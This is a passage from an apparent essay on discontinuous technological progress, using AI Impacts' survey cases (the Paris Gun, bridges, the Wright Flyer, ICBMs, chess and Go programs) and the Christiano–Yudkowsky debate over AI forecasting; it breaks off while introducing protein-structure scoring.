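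However, the jump itself is doubtful. The one-mile figure can't be the record for all objects, because AI Impacts' own list includes a balloon that reached 7,280 metres in 1803. The list also seems to omit sounding balloons, the small unmanned balloons that carried weather observers' instruments. Tsiolkovsky's *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903), written in 1898, says they had already reached 22 km. A photograph in NOAA's *Beginning of the ascent of sounding balloons at Avalon* documents a flight to 23,870 metres in 1913. *Twenty-Three Miles High* (1914), in the New Zealand newspaper King Country Chronicle, reports flights to 30,400 metres in South Dakota in 1910 and then to 37,000 metres at Pavia in Italy. Goddard's *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919) gives the balloons' range as about 20 miles, or 32 km.

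These figures almost eliminate the jump. If the record rose from 22 km in 1898 to 37 km in 1914, it gained about 0.94 km a year, which predicts 40.75 km for 1918. The Paris Gun reached 42.3 km, less than two years ahead of trend. A newspaper report is weak evidence for the Pavia flight, but if we exclude that flight and use the 1910 balloon instead, the gun is still only about nine years ahead. A trend from the 1803 balloon to the Pavia flight puts the gun about 16 years ahead, which would count as a jump but is far less than 227 years.

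AI Impacts said it might have missed records between 1893 and 1918, but thought this fairly unlikely. The gun may still be a jump among projectiles, but as a jump in altitude it probably doesn't belong on the survey's list of ten large, robust events. The corrected history slightly supports the claim that heavy investment makes progress smooth, because weather observers in many countries were regularly sending up balloons and had already raised the record most of the way to the gun's altitude.

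The Treaty of Versailles banned the gun. In the 1930s, the German army turned to rockets as a replacement, and that work led to the V-2, which reached 85 km in 1942.

### The George Washington Bridge

The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a main span of 1,067 metres. The previous record holder, the Ambassador Bridge in Detroit, spanned 564 metres. AI Impacts found eight jumps in the history of bridge spans, but Grace considers the George Washington Bridge the only one clearly outside the earlier pattern.

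The Port of New York Authority, a public body, built the bridge to carry traffic between New York and New Jersey. It wasn't trying to set a record, and the width of the river roughly determined how long the bridge had to be. But the crossing was unusually valuable, and in 2016 the bridge was still the busiest in the world for motor vehicles.

A new design theory also helped. Engineers normally stiffened the deck of a long suspension bridge with deep trusses, making it about 60 times as long as it was thick. Othmar Ammann, who designed the George Washington Bridge, relied on deflection theory, which held that a longer deck needs less stiffness in proportion to its length because its own weight resists movement. His deck was about 350 times as long as it was thick. For a span of 1,067 metres, that meant a thickness of about 3 metres instead of about 18.

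Bridge-building was hardly neglected in 1931. Engineers had been lengthening spans for more than a century, and governments paid for bridges where traffic justified them. But it was rare for a crossing to be valuable enough to justify the cost of a span that long at a time when an engineer was willing to trust an unconfirmed theory.

### Are product features neglected?

The survey found that jumps were most common in product features. Its other types of metric include product performance, such as how much cotton a person can gin in a day, and technical features, such as the brightness of a light source. The figures below include jumps that were not robust.

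| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps per trend | Large jumps per trend | Trends with any jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 81% |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Measures of product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 33% |
| Other types | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Everything except product features | 22 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 32% |

The gap between product features and product performance is what you would expect if progress is smoother when people work towards it directly. People who build products care about performance, and may pay attention to a feature only when it helps performance. But this can't be the whole explanation, because technical features are also incidental to most of the work that affects them, and they had fewer than a quarter as many jumps per trend as product features.

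The survey also counts ship size as a feature, even though navies badly wanted bigger ships. The average depends heavily on a few overlapping trends. The two series for naval ships contain 17 of the 73 jumps in product features, and the four series for the heights of structures contain at least 20 more. Some buildings appear in several of the height series, so the 16 trends are far from 16 independent tests.

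Selection could exaggerate the difference further. Grace notes that people may be better at spotting jumps in product features, in which case the features they suggested would be unusually prone to jumps. Product features are also easier to measure, so researchers are more likely to find any jumps in them.

Object size may explain the pattern just as well as weak aim does. Trends in the size of objects had more than five jumps each, compared with an average of about two across all trends. People can often build a bigger ship or tower by buying more material, without waiting for a discovery. Such objects are also built as complete units and in small numbers, so years may pass between records.

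Container ships suggest that this unevenness can persist in a competitive industry where size is directly valuable, because larger ships carry each container more cheaply. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *The Largest Available Containership, 1970-2024 (in TEUs)* describes the largest ships as growing through rather sudden changes, with one company introducing a bigger class and others quickly following. By the ten-year standard, these changes may count only as steps. Sudden advances in skyscraper height are harder to blame on people not aiming for height, since developers often want the record itself. Yet the Burj Khalifa, completed in 2009, was about 90 years ahead of the trend for buildings.

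### One sponsor with a lot of money

All of these projects were expensive. The Great Eastern's owners owed $5,000 a day in interest, and Field needed support from two governments and several rounds of private investment. Whether such a case counts as low effort depends on when you measure. Hardly anyone was spending money on ships of that size before Brunel's project, but one company spent heavily during it.

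This resembles the surge calculation, in which a rich newcomer could transform a small field but not a large one. Here, though, much of the money bought size rather than knowledge. Brunel's backers could build the largest ship in the world by paying for a much larger hull than anyone else thought worth having, without repeating decades of other people's research.

Neglect can therefore leave a gap between what people could build and what they have built, but someone needs a reason to pay to close it. Otherwise the record stands, as the Great Eastern's record for length did for 41 years. In such a field, a forecaster would learn more from asking who might soon want an enormous ship than from extending the trend in ship size.

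The cable fits this account less well. Field's investors were paying for the first telegraph across the Atlantic, not a larger version of an existing one. Even a well-funded industry would have had to go from no cable to a complete one.

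## The Wright Flyer, the first Atlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile

Like the telegraph cable, aircraft and missiles could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could get all the way across. Their development was funded very differently. The Wright brothers, who made bicycles, paid for their own work on powered flight. About fifty years later, the United States and the Soviet Union were competing to build missiles that could carry warheads between continents. If effort makes progress smooth, the later records should have risen more gradually than the earlier ones.

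### The Wrights and Langley

Wilbur and Orville Wright ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, and had spent about $1,000 on flight by the end of 1903. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had $50,000 from the War Department and further money from the Smithsonian. He also had a head start, because one of his unmanned steam-powered models had flown more than half a mile in 1896.

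Langley put much of his effort into power. His full-sized machine had an engine of about 52 horsepower, while the Wrights flew with 12. A catapult launched Langley's machine from a houseboat on the Potomac in October 1903 and again on 8 December, and both times it fell into the river. The pilot, Charles Manly, had never practised flying it.

The Wrights thought learning to fly would be the hard part. A new pilot in an untested aircraft will probably crash, so they started with gliders, which they flew like kites before riding them. They made hundreds of glides in 1902 alone. They learned to bank by twisting the wings and to control the turn with a movable rudder. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published figures predicted, they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes.

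None of this cost much. On 17 December 1903, nine days after Langley's second crash, the Wrights' Flyer made four flights, the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds. Langley's better-funded team had not tried a cheap and very effective method. But so few people were working on flight that this is weak evidence about what thousands of researchers would miss.

The Flyer was useless as transport. It carried one man in a roughly straight line for less than a minute, and a gust wrecked it the same day. In 1905 a successor flew 24 miles in circles, but the US Army didn't order an aeroplane from the Wrights until 1908.

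### Innovation or industry?

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky uses the Flyer as an example of something that either works or doesn't. He grants that the brothers built earlier prototypes, but says "they weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". He is right that a Flyer that much slower wouldn't have flown, because a wing's lift is proportional to the square of its airspeed. At a fifth of its top speed of 30 mph, the Flyer would have had a twenty-fifth of the lift. He groups the Flyer with the first nuclear reactor, which did almost nothing until it reached critical mass, and contrasts both with a settled manufacturing industry, where many small innovations add up to a 10 percent improvement each year.

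The Flyer had predecessors that flew, and only its combination of a pilot, good controls and an engine was new. The Wrights' 1902 glider already had good controls. Langley's unpiloted 1896 model had an engine and flew almost four times as far as the Flyer ever did.

The argument continued a week later, when Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how to forecast AI. Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether human-level AI would be more like an innovation or like a performance measure for a whole industry. He added that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. Christiano accepted the distinction between innovation and industry. He thought that innovations rarely have big effects because they start small, and that they become more like industries as they grow.

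Yudkowsky then offered the Flyer as an example as good as the atomic bomb. Christiano replied that the Flyer needed much more improvement before it could matter, and that aviation became an industry during that work. He thought this was "intimately related to why so few people were working on it". In a follow-up discussion, he split the idea into the belief that big results generally take a lot of work and the belief that more people are usually already doing that work when the returns are bigger.

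The early history of aviation fits this well. Few people worked on flight when a successful aircraft would have been nearly worthless (at least if balloons and airships count as a different field), and funding grew as aircraft became useful. But Christiano's reply also changes the metric, from whether a machine can fly to how much flying is worth. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that no general law of physics requires first versions to be weak, and that a prototype's impact depends on how it works. The Flyer had very little impact because of what engines and wings could do in 1903, but another technology might start out much stronger.

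Aeroplanes and rockets each produced one of the ten largest robust jumps in the AI Impacts survey, at a time when people were already working seriously on both. Christiano listed them among the many ordinary technologies he expected AI to resemble, with nuclear weapons as the exception, but he was talking about their effect on the world, and for that the comparison is reasonable.

### Speed that had to wait for range

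In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* gives their average speed as 106 knots (about 122 mph) and puts the flight 351 years ahead of trend. A liner had set the previous record, about 26 knots, in 1909.

Aviation was no longer a neglected field. Britain alone had built about 55,000 aircraft during the First World War, and Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic in a converted bomber with two 360-horsepower engines. Several teams were also competing to make the crossing first, for a £10,000 prize offered by the Daily Mail.

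The aircraft wasn't especially fast for its time. A French racing plane had reached 110 knots over a short course in 1913. Aircraft had been faster than ships for years, but this metric didn't count their speed until they could fly about 1,600 miles across the ocean. The 1919 flight set no record for airspeed, which has no distance threshold. The survey's only robust jump in airspeed came in 1956 with the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet.

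The 1903 Flyer shows how much the wait for enough range mattered. Even if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been a modest advance on the ships rather than a sudden jump. Its top speed was 30 mph, or about 26 knots, which the liners didn't reach until 1909. Grace points out that this would have put it only about six years ahead of them.

A rough calculation fills in the years between. A lead of 351 years in 1919 implies that the liners' record was rising by about 0.22 knots a year. Aircraft went from 26 knots to 106 in 16 years, or 5 knots a year. Suppose that both had improved at a constant rate, and that aircraft had gained enough range at some earlier date:

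| Year of first crossing | Aircraft speed (knots) | Liner trend (knots) | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 26 | 24.7 | 6 |
| 1908 | 51 | 25.8 | 114 |
| 1913 | 76 | 26.9 | 222 |
| 1919 | 106 | 28.2 | 351 |

Each year without an Atlantic crossing added about 22 years to the jump. To avoid a jump, aircraft would have had to cross within about ten weeks of the first powered flight. Real progress was less regular than this, and a harder push for range would have affected speed too. But even in 1909, Louis Blériot's flight of about 22 miles across the English Channel was a sensation. More money could probably have brought the Atlantic crossing forward by some years and made the jump smaller, but it's hard to see how any plausible amount could have removed it.

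In May 1919 a US Navy flying boat, the NC-4, had already made a slightly worse crossing, in stages. It took 19 days to get from New York to Lisbon, so it didn't affect the record for the fastest crossing, which liners held at under five days.

AI Impacts, however, takes the same data as weak support for the idea that jumps are associated with metrics that get less attention. Between 1841 and 1909, when liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial honour for the fastest crossing, the record had one jump, of exactly ten years. *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* describes steamship crossings falling from more than ten days in the late 1830s to about six by the 1870s. After 1919, when fewer people seem to have cared about the record, there were four more jumps, of 19 to 25 years each. In 1979, for example, a 1965 aircraft set the record for subsonic airliners, apparently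 on the spur of the moment.

"Weak" seems right. One of the four later jumps was Concorde, in 1973, and Britain and France had spent enormous sums on it, largely so that passengers could cross the Atlantic faster. But the SR-71, an American spy plane that beat Concorde's record the next year, had been flying since 1964. If the US Air Force had sent one across at full speed in the 1960s, Concorde would have set no record. The aviation industry had far more money than the shipping lines, but for long periods nobody spent it on breaking this record.

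The 1919 jump also barely changed how people travelled, which supports Christiano's point about importance. According to *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833*, regular commercial flights across the Atlantic began only after the Second World War, with piston-engined aircraft that took 16 or 17 hours. Liners were still setting records in 1952 and became obsolete in the 1960s.

### A missile can't cross an ocean slowly

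The Soviet R-7 was the first intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM. A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts to its target. After three failures, an R-7 flew from Baikonur to the Kamchatka peninsula on 21 August 1957. Grace's list of jumps dates the missile to 1958. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots, around 500 years ahead of trend.

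Grace calculates that the first intercontinental missile cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The 14 hours seem to come from a 1945 speed record of 288 knots. The first jet airliners crossed the Atlantic in 7 hours in 1958, and at that speed the longer trip from Moscow would have taken nine or ten hours. The missile was still more than 20 times as fast as the jets.

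So the jump was bigger than the one in 1919, although governments had been paying for large rockets since the 1930s. The reason is that a ballistic missile's range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees, the most efficient angle, travels

range = speed² ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For a range of 1,600 miles, or 2,575 km, the launch speed has to be about 5,000 metres per second. Some 70 percent of that is horizontal, which works out at roughly 6,900 knots. The Earth's curvature lowers the figure somewhat. AI Impacts also worked the other way, and found that the first ICBM would have needed a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots to be less than a century ahead of trend. A missile that slow would have come down within 300 km.

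The rockets had improved in stages. Germany's V-2 had a range of about 200 miles in 1944, and Soviet missiles could travel several times that distance by the mid-1950s. These improvements did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic. The jump in that record would also appear on a graph of performance against spending, because a ballistic missile cannot cross an ocean at 1,000 knots, however much is spent on it. A jump on such a graph can therefore come from a threshold, even if nobody has found an unusually cheap idea.

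In the United States, a rich sponsor tried to build the intermediate steps. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005), the Air Force expected winged, jet-propelled missiles to be a necessary stage before ballistic ones. It cancelled its main ballistic project in the budget cuts of 1947, revived it in 1951, and for some time afterwards still gave most of its missile money to the winged designs. One of these, the Snark, flew 4,400 miles in October 1957, two months after the R-7. It was no faster than a jet bomber, so it wouldn't have changed the speed record much even if it had come first. The Navaho, another winged missile, was meant to fly at about three times the speed of sound, but the Air Force gave up on it in July 1957. It would itself have been about 70 years ahead of the trend implied by AI Impacts' figures.

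Ballistic missiles were thus a neglected approach within a well-funded American effort, and this neglect probably delayed the United States by several years. It didn't create the jump, though. The first successful Atlas, the American ICBM, flew in December 1957, and another covered its full range in November 1958, so without the R-7 the record would have jumped by nearly the same amount about a year later.

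More effort might even have made the jump in speed larger. An earlier Atlantic flight would have used a slower aircraft, but an intercontinental missile needs the same speed in any year. An ICBM built in 1947 would therefore have been just as fast, and the aircraft it overtook would have been slower.

Spending may have shortened the time between a record flight and the technology becoming important in practice. Aircraft took about 40 years after the first Atlantic flight to replace passenger liners. The R-7, the first intercontinental missile, was a poor weapon, and in 1961 American satellite images showed that the Soviet Union had only about six ICBMs. But by 1964 the United States had as many ICBMs on alert as bombers.

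### Seeing the jump coming

Grace suggests that someone could have predicted the missile jump by watching rockets as well as aircraft. In 1944, thirteen years before the R-7, the V-2's range implied a horizontal speed of over 2,000 knots. Crossing the Atlantic required about eight times that range and, since range grows with the square of speed, a little under three times the speed. Anyone who expected rockets to keep improving could have worked out that the first one to cross the ocean would be far faster than any aircraft.

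The same was true of aircraft in 1913, when the Daily Mail announced its prize. The fastest planes could already fly about four times as fast as a liner, so the record was likely to jump once one could cross the Atlantic. A forecaster who looked only at past crossings would have seen successive ships gaining a fifth of a knot a year.

Dates were harder to predict. In 1947 Thomas Power, an American general, predicted that subsonic bombers would do all long-range bombing for the next ten years, and the Air & Space Forces Association judges that he was right. Early atomic bombs weighed five tons, and a missile with a range of 5,000 miles might have landed 75 miles from its target. In 1951 the Air Force wanted an 8,000-pound warhead, and the manufacturer thought carrying it might require a rocket 160 feet long. Then the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and scientists concluded that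 a 1,500-pound warhead could be powerful enough. The Air Force reduced the required warhead weight to 3,000 pounds and the planned rocket length to 75 feet. It also relaxed the required accuracy from 1,500 feet to two or three miles, since a more powerful bomb could destroy its target from farther away. Power probably had some luck, because the timing of the American missile depended on a bomb that nobody had built when he made his prediction.

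## Go and chess programs

A program that plays a board game can get slightly better every year, because it doesn't have to pass a threshold, such as crossing an ocean, before its progress counts. Chess and Go therefore give a cleaner test of how effort affects progress than aircraft or missiles do. The two games are similar problems, since in both, two players take turns and can see everything on the board. But for decades, far more people competed to build strong chess programs than strong Go programs.

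Programmers measure strength in both games with Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how well the stronger one will score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76 percent on average, and a player rated 400 points above scores about 91 percent. Go players also measure gaps in skill in stones, the number of extra stones the weaker player would need at the start to make the game even.

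### Chess

Alan Turing published the first full chess program in 1951, having worked it out on paper. By the 1980s there were enough programs for the Swedish Chess Computer Association to publish ratings, based on games between the programs on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more in the top rating between 1984 and 2018. Progress was so regular that the most notable departure was in 2008, when the best program was four years ahead of trend.

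The top chess program's rating was 1,631 in 1984, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and 3,529 in 2019, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. It rose by about 54 points a year. To count as a jump, a new program would have had to be about 540 points above the trend, which is ten years of progress at that rate. A program that far ahead would score 96 percent against one on the trend.

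Part of the 2008 jump came from the association's move to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points, or more than two years of progress. A strong new program, Rybka 3, also took the lead that year. CCRL, a separate rating list, didn't change its hardware in 2008. In CCRL's single-processor ratings, as given in rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, Rybka 3 raised the record by 87 points, compared with an average of 39 a year between 2006 and 2021. That put it only about one year ahead of the trend, and no program broke its record in 2009.

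Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, had no effect on the Swedish list, because it ran on hundreds of specialised chess chips instead of standard hardware. Its two matches against Kasparov give a rough estimate of how fast it improved. In February 1996 it lost 4–2 (Internet Chess Club, 2025), which corresponds to a rating about 120 points below his. After a heavy upgrade it won the 1997 match 3½–2½, which corresponds to about 60 points above him. In 15 months it had made a little over three years of ordinary progress, which put it about two years further ahead of the trend. This is only a guess, because the two matches had twelve games in total. If Kasparov had won one of the games he lost in 1997, most of the gain would disappear.

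Neural networks didn't cause a jump in chess either. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), reached a rating of just under 3,500 in 2017, by Grace's reading of a small, unclearly labelled chart. If that scale matches the Swedish one, which is far from certain, AlphaZero was one to two years ahead of trend. Ordinary chess programs began using neural networks to judge positions around 2020. The CCRL record rose by 56 points in 2019, 38 in 2020 and 27 in 2021.

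Programs at this level may be improving more than their ratings show. Friedel, in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, doubts that any player or program will get past about 4,000, since a program that almost never loses can't raise its rating much further. But this ceiling can't explain why ratings rose so regularly in the 1980s and 1990s, when the best programs were more than 1,000 points lower.

Competition is a plausible explanation. Between 2006 and 2021 the lead on the CCRL list passed from Rybka to Houdini, Komodo and Stockfish, and then back and forth between Stockfish and programs derived from it. Some of these were small projects. Robert Houdart, for example, wrote Houdini alone, but he borrowed many ideas from two open-source programs. Rivals could therefore pick up good ideas quickly instead of starting from scratch.

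Steadily improving computers probably helped too. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* attributes roughly half of the progress in chess to hardware, though it calls the estimates very noisy. A comparison of Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021, in *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, attributes 30 to 50 percent of the improvement to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. Chess programmers got faster computers every year whether or not anyone was spending money on chess, so some of the smoothness came from steady progress in the chip industry.

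*A closer look at chess scalings* puts the "hardware overhang" in chess at about ten years, meaning that better software could have reached the same strength on computers about a decade older. In principle, one much better program could have made up that decade at once, but programmers found the improvements a few at a time.

### Go before AlphaGo

A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program can't get far by checking every possibility. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of his thesis. Individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most of the later ones.

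Go programs nevertheless improved by about one stone a year for three decades, according to AI Impacts' summary, which draws on a 2013 study by Grace. The early data are poor. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites a warning by David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs, that early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no proper ratings. Progress in one series of prize matches was also uneven. The handicap that programs needed to beat strong young players fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, while another three years brought no recorded progress. But a gain of four stones in a year puts a program only about three years ahead of the trend.

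The biggest new idea of the period was Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating thousands of games from it. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, published an early version in 2006. The method took programs to a strong amateur level and spread to other areas of AI, but it came nowhere near raising the record by ten stones at once.

A few hobbyists and academics kept Go programs improving at a fairly constant pace for thirty years, possibly because computers also got faster each year. This counts against the idea that neglect by itself makes progress jumpy. Instead, neglect left the field open to a much richer newcomer.

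### AlphaGo and its successors

The newcomer was DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described its program AlphaGo, which added two neural networks to tree search. One network, trained on 30 million positions from human games, suggested promising moves. The other estimated who was winning. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. A single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

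The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, puts the team at 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two on a rival project at Facebook. DeepMind also had far more hardware, using 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs) against Fan Hui. Brundage couldn't find another Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, although Facebook's used up to 64 GPUs.

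AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it learned without human games, by playing 29 million games against itself over 40 days. After three days of training, a smaller version won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The smaller version played on a single machine with four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, while its opponent used 48.

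### How far ahead of trend?

AI Impacts didn't include Go in its survey, so the best-known estimate of the jump is one Christiano made during his discussion with Yudkowsky in September 2021. The best programs of 2012 were roughly as strong as a good amateur, AlphaGo was four or five handicap stones better than that, and its successor was about eight stones better than AlphaGo. After subtracting the normal trend and about three stones for extra computing power, Christiano estimated that DeepMind was about six years ahead. He lowered this to five because he thought the ratings slightly exaggerated the margin.

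Yudkowsky was suspicious of handicap stones as a unit. He asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps, and worried that somebody had searched for a measure that made the jump look predictable in hindsight. He also doubted that the new program could be eight stones better than AlphaGo. He said it wouldn't have shocked him if even a perfect player couldn't give Lee Sedol nine stones and win.

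Go players had similar doubts about converting Elo ratings into handicap stones. In a 2018 forum discussion, *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, one player compared it to converting apples into volts. Another, seberle, recalled reading that some professionals thought top players would need no more than four stones against perfect play.

Christiano explained that he was only using "stone" as a name for a fixed Elo gap, which DeepMind had set at 230 points, and that the graph of the earlier trend dated from before AlphaGo. Later that day he redid the estimate directly in Elo. He took the earlier rate of progress to be about 200 points a year and DeepMind's best program to be about 3,200 points above the 2012 system:

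3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend

Christiano took off at least two years for faster hardware. He also allowed for self-play, because ratings based on games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the gaps between them. This left seven to nine years, though he later said his overall best guess was probably ten. Yudkowsky's suspicion of stones was reasonable, since the estimate doubled once Christiano stopped using them.

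Christiano called the stronger of the two programs AlphaZero, but he took its rating of 5,185 from a chart of AlphaGo Zero. Subtracting the 3,200-point gap gives a rating of about 1,985 for the 2012 system, which he didn't name. It was probably Crazy Stone or Zen, the strongest commercial programs before AlphaGo, since Brundage describes a basic version of AlphaGo rated around 2,200 as only slightly better than those two.

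If so, 2012 may be the wrong date for the baseline. DeepMind tested AlphaGo against Crazy Stone and Zen for its 2016 paper, and if their ratings belong to 2015, AlphaGo Zero made 16 years of progress in two years, which put it 14 years ahead of the trend. The result also depends on the assumed trend. If programs improved by one stone, or 230 points, a year, 3,200 points is only 14 years of progress, and AlphaGo Zero was nine years ahead with a 2012 baseline. Small changes to the assumptions can therefore change whether AlphaGo Zero passes the ten-year threshold.

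DeepMind's ratings for earlier versions show how the lead built up. These figures use Christiano's 200 points a year, with no allowance for hardware or self-play:

| Version | Date | Chips used in play | Elo rating | Years ahead (2012 baseline) | Years ahead (2015 baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
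| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 11.0 | 14.0 |

Each version improved on the one before it by at most about six years of progress at the earlier rate. A jump is a single advance, so strictly speaking Go may not have had one. It had four large steps in two years, all from the same laboratory. Comparing only Crazy Stone with AlphaGo Zero makes these steps look like one very large jump.

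The size of the self-play problem is hard to estimate. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, which corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points. The gap in their ratings is slightly smaller, at 327, so it at least doesn't look inflated. But the two programs have nearly the same design, so the match is little evidence of how much stronger either was than a program of a different kind.

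### Who should have been surprised?

Yudkowsky repeatedly argued that AlphaGo should have surprised people who expect smooth progress. According to a reader's summary in a comment on the discussion, Christiano denied being particularly surprised, and wanted Yudkowsky either to stop claiming AlphaGo as a success for his view or to make predictions about similar events.

Silver, Huang and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Brundage considers this a selective account of what experts believed. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, one year too early. Around the start of 2015, Michael Bowling, a researcher who had worked on computer poker, told Brundage it would take five years at most. At a meeting about a year before AlphaGo, specialists in game AI generally agreed that Google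 or another company could speed up progress with a concerted effort.

These forecasts were about when a program would beat the best humans, and AlphaGo did so close to schedule. Progress had slowed after Yamashita made his forecast, but it picked up just before AlphaGo, as other programmers started using neural networks. Facebook's program gained two or three ranks in a few months. More surprisingly, DeepMind's programs kept improving after AlphaGo's win and went far beyond the best humans within two years.

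Christiano asked Yudkowsky to guess what a graph of chess strength looked like. Yudkowsky thought it would jump a little for Deep Blue, level off and jump again for DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. The rating lists show neither jump. This counts only slightly against him, because the Swedish list would not have included a machine with its own special chips.

### More money or better ideas?

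Christiano explains the progress in Go by saying that "there was extremely little investment in playing better go" before DeepMind arrived. Evidence from chess supports this explanation well. DeepMind used much the same method on both games, but its results were around a decade ahead of trend in Go and at most a year or two ahead in chess, where decades of competition had left fewer easy gains.

The comparison isn't perfect. Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind wasn't trying especially hard to raise the chess record, because it wanted simple code that could handle several games. Conventional search also works much better in chess than in Go, so neural networks offered a smaller improvement there.

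Hardware explains a lot of AlphaGo's initial lead. Brundage notes that in DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2,200 to well over 3,000 depending only on how many processors it used. At 200 points a year, that difference is at least four years of progress. With one GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the latest version of Zen.

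But hardware used in play can't explain the next advance, because AlphaGo Master was about 1,700 points stronger than AlphaGo Fan and used 4 TPUs instead of 176 GPUs. Google DeepMind (2017) attributes this growing efficiency first to better hardware and more recently to better algorithms. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested two changes to the networks while holding the training data fixed. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition, added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Each gain equaled about three years of progress at the old rate.

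A larger team could have found these improvements by trying more things, but the number of people alone probably doesn't explain the jump. If ten people had worked full time on Go for the thirty years before DeepMind, they would have put in 300 person-years. Twenty people working for three years would add only 60, an increase of a fifth. In the earlier example of a surge, where cumulative spending normally grew by 10 percent a year, sixteen years of progress required it to grow more than fourfold. The ten people are a guess, but the past effort would have to be very small for DeepMind's staff to have quadrupled it. If spending explains the jump, most of the money must have gone to computers, including those that DeepMind used for training.

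Plotting playing strength against total spending on Go programs would help show whether DeepMind's lead came from a surge in spending or from unusually good ideas. Brundage drew part of such a graph in 2016, plotting AlphaGo's rating against the number of GPUs. He extended the line and estimated that more computing power alone might be enough to match Lee Sedol. *A closer look at chess scalings* similarly relates chess strength to computing power. But these comparisons leave out salaries and the cost of training, and Brundage's covers only one program.

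Anyone who draws the full graph must decide whose spending to count. Yudkowsky argued in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. Much of that technology came from image recognition, where companies and universities had been investing heavily for years. If the graph leaves out their spending, DeepMind's programs will look remarkably cheap. If it includes all their spending, it will show heavy earlier investment in methods that would work for Go, though for most of that time hardly anyone had tried them on the game.

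## Protein structure prediction

AlphaGo overtook a handful of small projects, but in 2018 DeepMind entered a field where about a hundred groups were competing to predict the shapes of proteins. If effort makes progress smooth, a newcomer should have found it much harder to get far ahead in this field than in Go.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, fairly easily. But finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. Researchers have therefore spent decades trying to compute the shape from the sequence.

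Since 1994, researchers have tested their prediction methods every two years at CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes haven't yet been published and send their sequences to the competing groups. Groups usually have three weeks to reply, and automatic servers have 72 hours (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. Nobody can look up the answers, so CASP gives an unusually trustworthy record of progress.

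The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. An assessor lays the predicted shape over the real one and checks one carbon atom in each amino acid:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

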